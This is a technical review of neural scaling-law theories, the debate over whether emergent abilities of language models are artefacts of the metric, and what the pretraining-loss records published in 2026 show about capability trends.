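A transformer represents each token internally as a list of m numbers, where m is its width. The width is at most a few thousand in most of the models studied, while the vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens. Networks can still represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature also produces a faint false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

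The size of this interference follows from geometry. Two random directions in m dimensions can be represented by vectors of length 1. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap between the vectors is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average. A squared error caused by overlaps therefore falls as 1/m, and doubling the width m halves it. At a width of 1,000, the typical overlap is about 0.03.

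*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this on a small network that compresses up to 10,240 features into m numbers and reconstructs them. A training setting controlled the degree of superposition by shrinking the weights or pushing them toward a fixed length. With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on the feature frequencies, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies fell with rank as a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

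The data can still change the exponent. When feature frequency fell as rank^(−a), the measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so the 1/m law fails once a is above 1.5. For token frequencies in language, a is close to 1, well below that threshold, so the law should hold if tokens are the right features to count.

Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models in these families tend to be deeper as well as wider, so the exponent reflects both. They also found that the mean squared overlap between token vectors falls roughly as 1/m. This only weakly supports the theory, because overlaps between random vectors would fall the same way.

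Mechanisms other than superposition can produce the same exponent. The averaging over groups of neurons described by Liu and Tegmark also gives 1/width scaling, as does the random variation between very wide networks that Bahri and colleagues studied.

### Averaging across layers

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector that represents a token. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured these updates in Pythia models. In a model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers rotated this vector by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the angles were roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. This suggests that most layers perform the same task in similar, imperfect ways instead of each performing a different one.

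If each of a network's ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors partly cancel, and their sum is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

The same researchers fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width, depth and data, and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08, 1.2 ± 0.3 and 0.30 ± 0.01 respectively. The depth exponent is too uncertain for the fit to be a strong confirmation.

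The depth exponent can also be 1 if the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, much as a computer solves a differential equation. In simulations, the exponent was about 1 early in training and rose to 3 as training finished. Sharply peaked targets slowed training and kept the exponent near 1 for longer. Liu and colleagues prefer averaging as the explanation, partly because a fully trained model on a smooth path should have an exponent of 3. This reason is not very strong, since the Chinchilla models were not trained to completion. Their better evidence is that successive updates in real models point in nearly unrelated directions, which a smooth path would not produce.

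It is also unclear why the layers should be so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes this gap and looks for an explanation in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use.

### Softmax and the one-third law

A language model scores every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network needs a large gap between that token's score and the others, so training has to make the scores large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the growth of the scores alone can produce a power law. Let β be the typical spread of the scores, and let τ be training time, counted in steps weighted by the learning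 rate. The first step below follows a simpler argument from Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*.

1. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only needs larger scores. Measure the gap between the top two scores as a multiple of β, so that it stays the same when all the scores grow together. The remaining error comes from close calls, where this relative gap is less than about 1/β. If the data contain relative gaps of every size down to zero, the share of close calls is proportional to 1/β, and so is the excess loss L.
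2. Gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/β².
3. Hence dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², which gives β³ ∝ τ, or β ∝ τ^(1/3).
4. Since L ∝ 1/β, the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

Training eight times as long doubles the scores and halves the excess loss. This argument does not depend on the frequencies of words or skills. It applies only while β is large but still far below the value it needs to reach. Near that value, the loss falls exponentially. The loss also fell roughly exponentially in small networks with flat targets.

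Pythia's developers released checkpoints from many points in each model's training, so researchers can follow its loss over time. For four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, fitting the loss as a power law in training time plus a separate constant floor for each model gave exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. With the floors subtracted, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided, though the earliest part of training did not fit.

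The explanation needed revision. The 2026 paper on peaked distributions attributed the bottleneck to the output layer, but it also reported that Pythia's output scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. In the later paper, Liu and colleagues found that some attention scores did keep growing, roughly as τ^(1/3). They then trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The output scores leveled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and the end of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3.

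This was a good experiment because it removed one of the proposed causes. It also shows that a matching exponent can mislead, since 1/3 had seemed to support an account of the output layer that was at best incomplete.

### The proposed universality class

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add the three mechanisms together:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

They propose that current language models form a universality class, as fluids and one-axis magnets do. The models would all have the same exponents, and the data and the details of the architecture would affect only the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ.

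The Chinchilla exponents can be derived as follows. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), so width and depth should grow in proportion. Both then scale as N^(1/3), so the two model-size terms fall as N^(−1/3). If a model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data D, so the training-time term falls as D^(−1/3). Because the exponents are equal, N and D should grow at the same rate, and the excess loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6.

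These values agree well with the refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. Liu and Gore also fitted their formula to Pythia and to Farseer, a family trained independently of the other two, with the exponents held at the predicted values. The fits were good, but they test the formula's total loss better than its individual terms. Farseer's models keep width exactly proportional to depth, so the fit cannot separate their effects. For Pythia, the width and depth coefficients and the floor came from only six models.

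The random-graph results on natural text are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. With standard training rules, the average exponent for data was 0.51, well above 1/3. The exponent for model size was 0.35, but its closeness to 1/3 doesn't support the theory. All these models had two layers, and only the width m varied, from 64 to 2,048. Over that range the number of parameters, including embeddings, grows roughly as m^1.2, so a loss term proportional to 1/m should give an exponent of about 0.84. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, the exponent for data also varied, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

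Defenders can reply that the three laws hold only for large, well-trained models, which is why Liu and Gore left out the two smallest Pythia models. The restriction is fair, but it requires a way to tell in advance which models are large enough.

The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Wilson's renormalization group starts from the interactions in a material and shows which details stop mattering. The derivation of the one-third law is somewhat similar, because the leading term of an expansion keeps the same power of β for many kinds of data. But the derivation covers one mechanism at a time, and the sum of the three terms is a proposal supported by fits.

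Qiu and colleagues found a collapse of loss curves that is closer to the physicists' data collapse, but it supports a weaker kind of universality. Their curves coincided across model sizes but differed between learning-rate schedules. They proved that this collapse requires the best loss at each compute budget, minus the floor, to follow a power law. Any exponent would satisfy that condition, so the collapse is not evidence for an exponent of 1/3 in particular.

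### Does the text set the exponent for data?

Cagnetta and colleagues also use the phrase "universality class", but with nearly the opposite meaning. For them, many architectures share an exponent because the text determines it. They predicted exponents of 0.185 for simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, while fits to Chinchilla give between 0.28 and 0.37.

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, the model's predictions are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies.

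This reconciliation has two problems. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text, so they did not measure the early part of a long training run. The order of the stages is also odd. If a shortage of text and slow growth of the scores both add to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent should dominate in the end. The exponent would then start near 1/3 and fall to 0.14 or 0.19, which is the reverse of the proposed order. That order works only if the limit set by the text disappears as training continues.

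Much of the conflict may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues left the floor out of their fits, an omission that Liu and colleagues criticize. A true exponent of 1/3 would be measured as 0.185 if 55% of the loss lay above the floor, and as 0.141 if 42% did. But this objection does not establish the one-third law, because including floors would probably raise the predicted exponents as well as the measured ones. The corrected theory might predict about 1/3 for some texts. The two accounts would then disagree mainly over whether stories and encyclopedia articles have the same exponent.

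The theories can also be combined to make a definite prediction. In the derivation from language statistics, the overall exponent is the smaller of γ/(2β) and δ, where γ and β (here the correlation exponent, not the spread of scores) come from the text, and δ describes how quickly a network learns to use the context within its reach. If the softmax bottleneck limits δ to 1/3, the exponent for data should be the smaller of γ/(2β) and 1/3. A text with a γ/(2β) of 0.2, measured with proper floors, should then not give an exponent of 1/3, however long the training.

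The proposal about stages is also testable if researchers measure how peaked the predictions are without looking at the loss exponent. They would have to say in advance when the exponent should change, and show that the text affects it only before then. If they call any run with a low exponent "early", the proposal predicts nothing and no result could count against either theory.

### Experiments that could decide

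The most direct experiment is to change the text, for example by shuffling the sentences within each story. The language-statistics theory predicts that this will change the exponent, while under universality only the coefficient can change.

Random graphs would allow a cleaner test of the softmax theory. An experimenter could bias the walks so that one neighbor is usually much more likely than the rest, by a margin that varies continuously from node to node, without introducing power laws into the data. If peaked distributions are the cause, the data exponent of 0.75 should fall toward 1/3 as the bias increases.

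Researchers could also separate the amount of text from the number of training steps, which grow together when a model sees each text once. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps is what matters, and that developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing good, varied text. The rival theory implies that the loss should level off once the network has used every correlation it can detect in that text, and fall further only with new text. A network that repeats a small collection too often starts to memorize it, so the experiment needs large collections and only a few repetitions.

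The best test of the width and depth laws would be a grid of large models in which width and depth vary independently. None of the three model families includes such a grid with a wide enough range.

### Slopes and shifts

The two theories differ on which of a developer's changes alter the slope of the excess loss on a log-log plot and which only move the line up or down.

| Change | If text sets the exponent | If generic mechanisms set it |
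|---|---|---|
| Text with different correlations | New slope | Shift |
| New architecture | Shift, if it learns quickly from context | Shift, unless it removes a bottleneck |
| New optimizer | Shift | Shift, unless it outpaces gradient descent |
| More passes over the same text | Little gain | Further progress along the curve |

Existing evidence mostly suggests that better training methods shift the loss curve without changing its exponent. Liu and Gore cite work on the optimizer Muon, which seems to speed up training by a constant factor and leave the exponent about the same. The difference between exponents of 0.35 and 0.5 in the small transformers may be an exception, if the training rules caused it. In the 2026 essay *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu expects new architectures to produce steeper slopes, for example ones whose layers do different jobs instead of averaging. His most optimistic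 estimate is that excess loss would fall as compute to the power −1/2. Halving the excess loss would then take 4 times the compute, compared with 64 times at the present exponent of about −1/6.

Forecasters can handle a shift in the loss curve much more easily than a change in its slope. If a method lowers the excess loss by 10% in small models and leaves the exponent at 1/6, it will also lower it by 10% in large ones, which is equivalent to using about 1.9 times the compute. If a method instead raises the exponent from 1/6 to 0.2 and matches the old recipe at the smallest scale, its excess loss will be 26% lower than the old recipe's after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Test runs that cover only a hundredfold range would show a 14% gap, and a modest error in the estimated loss floor could hide much of it.

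## Sudden jumps in task scores: emergent abilities and the choice of metric

A developer who could forecast a model's loss exactly would still not know which tasks the model will be able to do. On some tasks, scores stay flat as the loss falls steadily, then rise steeply. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether these jumps come from the models or from how people score them.

### The original claim

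Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. Their evidence was a set of plots of score against training compute, including these three:

- **Arithmetic.** On problems such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.
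- **MMLU**, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.
- **Word in Context**, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models were still at chance, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was not.

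GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was holding it back on Word in Context, and they suggested trying a different kind of model. But more scale turned out to be enough to improve performance on the task.

Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of over 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

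They also anticipated the main objection to their claim, that a score requiring an exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought exact-match scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

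### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a quantitative argument:

1. Suppose the loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as L = (N_c/N)^α.
2. The probability of getting a token right is then p = e^(−L), which also changes smoothly.
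3. If the answer has k tokens and the test requires all of them, the chance of passing is about p^k, or e^(−kL), assuming that errors on different tokens are independent.

With k = 20, models with p = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 score about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.82. If the test instead counts correct tokens, they average 16, 18 and 19.8 out of 20. The next table applies the argument to models whose loss per token falls with an exponent of −0.5.

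| Parameters | Loss per token | Right tokens out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.000000002 |
| 10^9 | 0.32 | 14.6 | 0.002 |
| 10^10 | 0.10 | 18.1 | 0.14 |
| 10^11 | 0.032 | 19.4 | 0.53 |
| 10^12 | 0.010 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that small tests and widely spaced model sizes make the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model with 10^9 parameters has an 84% chance of getting none right, so it will probably seem unable to do the task. If a developer trained only the models with 10^9 and 10^11 parameters, the score would appear to jump from about zero to 53%.

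The formula also limits how sharp a rise the metric alone can produce. For the chance of a fully correct answer to rise from 10% to 90%, the total loss on the answer has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of 22. The factor is the same whether the answer has 5 tokens or 50, so a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If the loss on the task falls with an exponent of −0.5, the rise takes about 480 times as many parameters. A rise within a tenfold increase would need an exponent of about −1.3, far steeper than that of pretraining loss. The model would then be improving unusually fast on the task itself, whatever the metric. This calculation assumes that the model samples answers from its probabilities. Many tests instead take the most likely token each time, which can make the rise sharper.

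### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, the improvement looked smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

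These results support the argument well, but they come from only four models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Four points cannot rule out a real bend, especially in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models.

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most five of 39 BIG-Bench metrics produced jumps. Two of these metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labeled by hand as emergent. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics anyway. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's public outputs on the same tasks with a different metric, the jumps disappeared. They also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance.

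In their third test, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump in a network that improves smoothly, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

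The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, but public statements were less cautious. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### When all-or-nothing is the right measure

Some tasks are all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, the last column of the table above is the useful one, and it rises from almost zero to 82%.

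Under the mirage argument, the jump in usefulness is still real, but an analyst could have predicted it by measuring the probability of a correct token in smaller models. This is a valuable result about predictability, though people sometimes read it as a claim that nothing important changed.

A smooth metric also doesn't necessarily measure capability more accurately. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can correspond to a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Rescaling the vertical axis can make almost any rising curve look gradual or abrupt, but it cannot make a flat section rise. The stronger evidence for the mirage argument is therefore that finer measurements showed progress where exact accuracy had shown none.

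### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether jumps still appear when the metric is changed. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 test sets against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size.

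On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores improved. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school math problems in English and in Chinese.

Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, stayed flat until the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

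The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions whose answers are equally often A, B, C and D, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which the mirage paper showed smooth improvement. If they are right about how that paper scaled its scores, only the largest model beat the equivalent baseline, and the smooth curves may mostly show small models becoming less overconfident.

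This is good evidence that the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval are not just an effect of counting right answers. But scores rise gradually once the loss falls below the threshold, so the curves bend there rather than jump. For GSM8K, Du and colleagues report only exact-answer accuracy, and the solutions take several steps, so the mirage argument could still explain that threshold.

It is less clear what the models learn at a loss of 2.2. Other researchers attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the reading test RACE has a similar format and its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four test sets where scores improved late are harder.

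The value 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Even within a single training recipe, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in model size. If the loss floor is 1.8 and the exponent for model size is −0.35, a model must be 2.3 times as large to reach a loss of 2.1 as to reach 2.2. This helps explain why the same ability appears at very different sizes in different model families.

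### Probability on the wrong answers

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly only if it gives the right option more probability than each wrong one, so its loss on the right option is not enough to predict its score. Du and colleagues note that an earlier study found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks by measuring only the right options. In that study, the wrong options also became more probable for most of training, and the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only near the end.

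Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined this problem in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The scorer converts the model's loss on the right option into a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the other listed options, and records only whether the right option was the most probable. The paper found that each step weakens the relationship between score and scale. The comparison with specific wrong options weakens it most, because their probabilities fluctuate as models grow.

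For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 1% and the best wrong option 0.5%, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model that has learned to answer with one of the listed options might give the right option 30% and the best wrong option 40%. From the small model to the larger one, the loss on the right option falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but the score on the question drops from 1 to 0.

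Predicting a multiple-choice score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which the paper suggests may have scaling laws of their own. This differs from the problem in the mirage argument, where the exact-match arithmetic score can be calculated from the probability of the right tokens alone.

### How many tasks scale regularly

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often task scores follow a predictable curve. For 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, they checked whether the score was a linear function of some simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted well. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shaped curve.

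Gadre and colleagues had found a regular relation between loss and the error averaged over many tasks. Both results can be true, because averaging hides the irregular tasks.

The 39% can vary between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks with those from a second group of models and found that the type of curve could change. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies differed in their models, prompts, and number of answer choices per question. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models, with at most a billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss.

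The text used to measure the loss also matters. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different mixture. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday events continue, the two groups followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score better despite a worse loss. On a conversational question-answering test, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

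These results limit the finding of Du and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal ability. Their models all learned from the same text, so their losses were comparable. Models that two developers trained on different data could have the same loss but different task scores.

### Abrupt changes inside networks

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) favors a stricter definition of emergence, which requires a system to reorganize itself in a way that permits a new and often simpler description. A jump in a score is not enough to show that this has happened, so researchers have to look inside the network.

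*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size that started from different random weights. In one test, a model saw a list of numbers that began to repeat and had to continue it. The probability of the right number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so a pass mark did not create this jump.

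The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens it uses. One head learned to attend to the previous token, and another learned to find where the current token had occurred before and copy the token that followed it. Together, such heads can continue any repeated sequence. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the jump by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposing them on the model from just before it. This immediately gave the earlier model most of the ability. That model could evidently already use the right tokens but had not yet learned where to find them.

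They also trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial problem in which each of 16 outputs depended on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in steps, and the losses on individual outputs showed that each step came when the network found the right inputs for one more output. When the researchers nudged the network's attention toward the right inputs, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

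These jumps happen over training time, but they can also cause jumps over model size. Larger Pythia models learned the repetition task earlier on average. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. If every model trains for the same number of steps, a plot of final scores against size will show a jump where the typical learning time drops below the length of training.

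Small networks that learn arithmetic-like problems may first memorize their training examples and then, long afterward, jump from chance to perfect answers on new ones, which researchers call grokking. Du and colleagues suggest that language models may do something similar for particular patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest of the text, but they did not test this idea.

Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The result contradicts the view that every threshold comes from the metric, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not claim that. The problem is also artificial, and models with dozens of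 layers may already exceed most such minimums.

### Luck across training runs

Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

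At many network sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, apart from one step between two and three layers, but the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose scores jumped as the networks grew and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

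Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs then rises in equal steps. An experimenter who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes from then on, which looks like a threshold. There is also a 41% chance that some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. This may explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found.

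When Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer, the runs still fell into two clusters. This counts against the mirage argument for these tasks. Networks far below the apparent threshold sometimes succeeded, which also counts against the idea that each ability appears at one particular size. However, networks with a single layer never managed the longer additions, however wide they were, so there was a true minimum depth for those.

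Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers used a substitute. They took Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, replaced part of the last layers with random weights, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions with half a billion parameters split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or more, while all the versions with 1.5 billion scored around or above chance. Guessing gives 25%, so the models near 0% were not answering in the right format. This experiment therefore mostly shows that relearning the format depends on luck, not that knowledge or reasoning in a fully trained frontier model does.

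Losses on the training text varied very little between these runs and formed a single cluster. So loss can be highly predictable even when success on a particular task depends partly on the seed.

### Telling the cases apart

The dispute has continued into 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls their suddenness contested. The year's new experiments, such as those by Baherwani and colleagues, use small models.

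The safety report also describes a jump with a different cause, a change in prompting. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, while larger size alone had brought no comparable gain. The benefit of such methods can also depend on scale. In Wei and colleagues' plots, step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters.

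The explanations predict different results in experiments that a developer could run:

| Cause of the jump | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Token probabilities in smaller models predict the score |
| Too few questions or model sizes | The jump spreads out when researchers add more of either |
| Change in the model | Probability moves from wrong answers to the right one over a narrow range of loss or training time |
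| Luck in training | New seeds at the same size give different results |
| New method | An old model improves with a new prompt |

A sudden jump can have more than one cause at once. For example, a network might learn a skill abruptly, at a time that depends on the random seed, and the scoring rule might then exaggerate the jump.

On this evidence, GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is largely an effect of exact scoring and widely spaced model sizes. The vision jumps are entirely due to the metric, which was chosen to produce them. The bends on MMLU and C-Eval in Du and colleagues' models reflect a change in what the models can do. So do Pythia's jumps on the repetition task, where researchers identified the cause by replacing the attention patterns.

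It is still unclear whether performance on Word in Context jumps suddenly with scale. Wei and colleagues saw the big improvement between PaLM models with 62 and 540 billion parameters, with no models in between, so the rise might be gradual. To find out, researchers would need several intermediate sizes, more than one seed at each, and the probabilities that the models gave to both answers. Outside researchers can seldom get such data for the largest models. For example, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the models were private.

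## Loss records published in 2026 and what they say about capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to models of that month, giving outside researchers some of the data they had lacked. A base model is a network that has finished pretraining but not post-training. Anthropic published its own record in December. With both records, researchers can examine how closely capability follows loss in the largest models.

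### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code. Private code makes a good test because models are unlikely to have seen it in training, and the company relied on it well before 2026. In an interview quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

Pachocki associates certain levels of loss with certain capabilities. The table follows the summary by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

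| Loss | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to the o-series models |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

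The differences look small when we convert them to probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Pachocki proposed common limits. Each developer would stop at a limit until it reached a particular safety milestone, such as better tools for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering.

### The bend in 2026

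Cotra and Denain, of the research nonprofit METR, got their slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

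The factor is so large partly because the first line covers two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, within about a year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then hardly moved for almost three years. GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's. Over the whole record, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, about a third of the 2026 rate.

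The bend in the plot of loss against release date neither confirms nor refutes a scaling law, because OpenAI's models do not share one training recipe. If the recipe were fixed and compute grew by the same factor every year, loss would fall by less each year. For loss to fall faster, as it did in 2026, OpenAI would have to increase compute more quickly or improve its recipe, and the plot would look the same either way.

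The record also can't show how big the 2026 advance was, because nobody knows the loss floor for this code. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902. The next table shows how much more compute its recipe would have needed to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, assuming an exponent of −1/6, roughly Chinchilla's value.

| Assumed floor | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times as much |
| 0.5 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 44 times |
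| 0.65 | 140 times |

### Is the bend real?

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token by about 0.045 and hides that much real progress. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the factor of seven. The tokenizer change could not have caused the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

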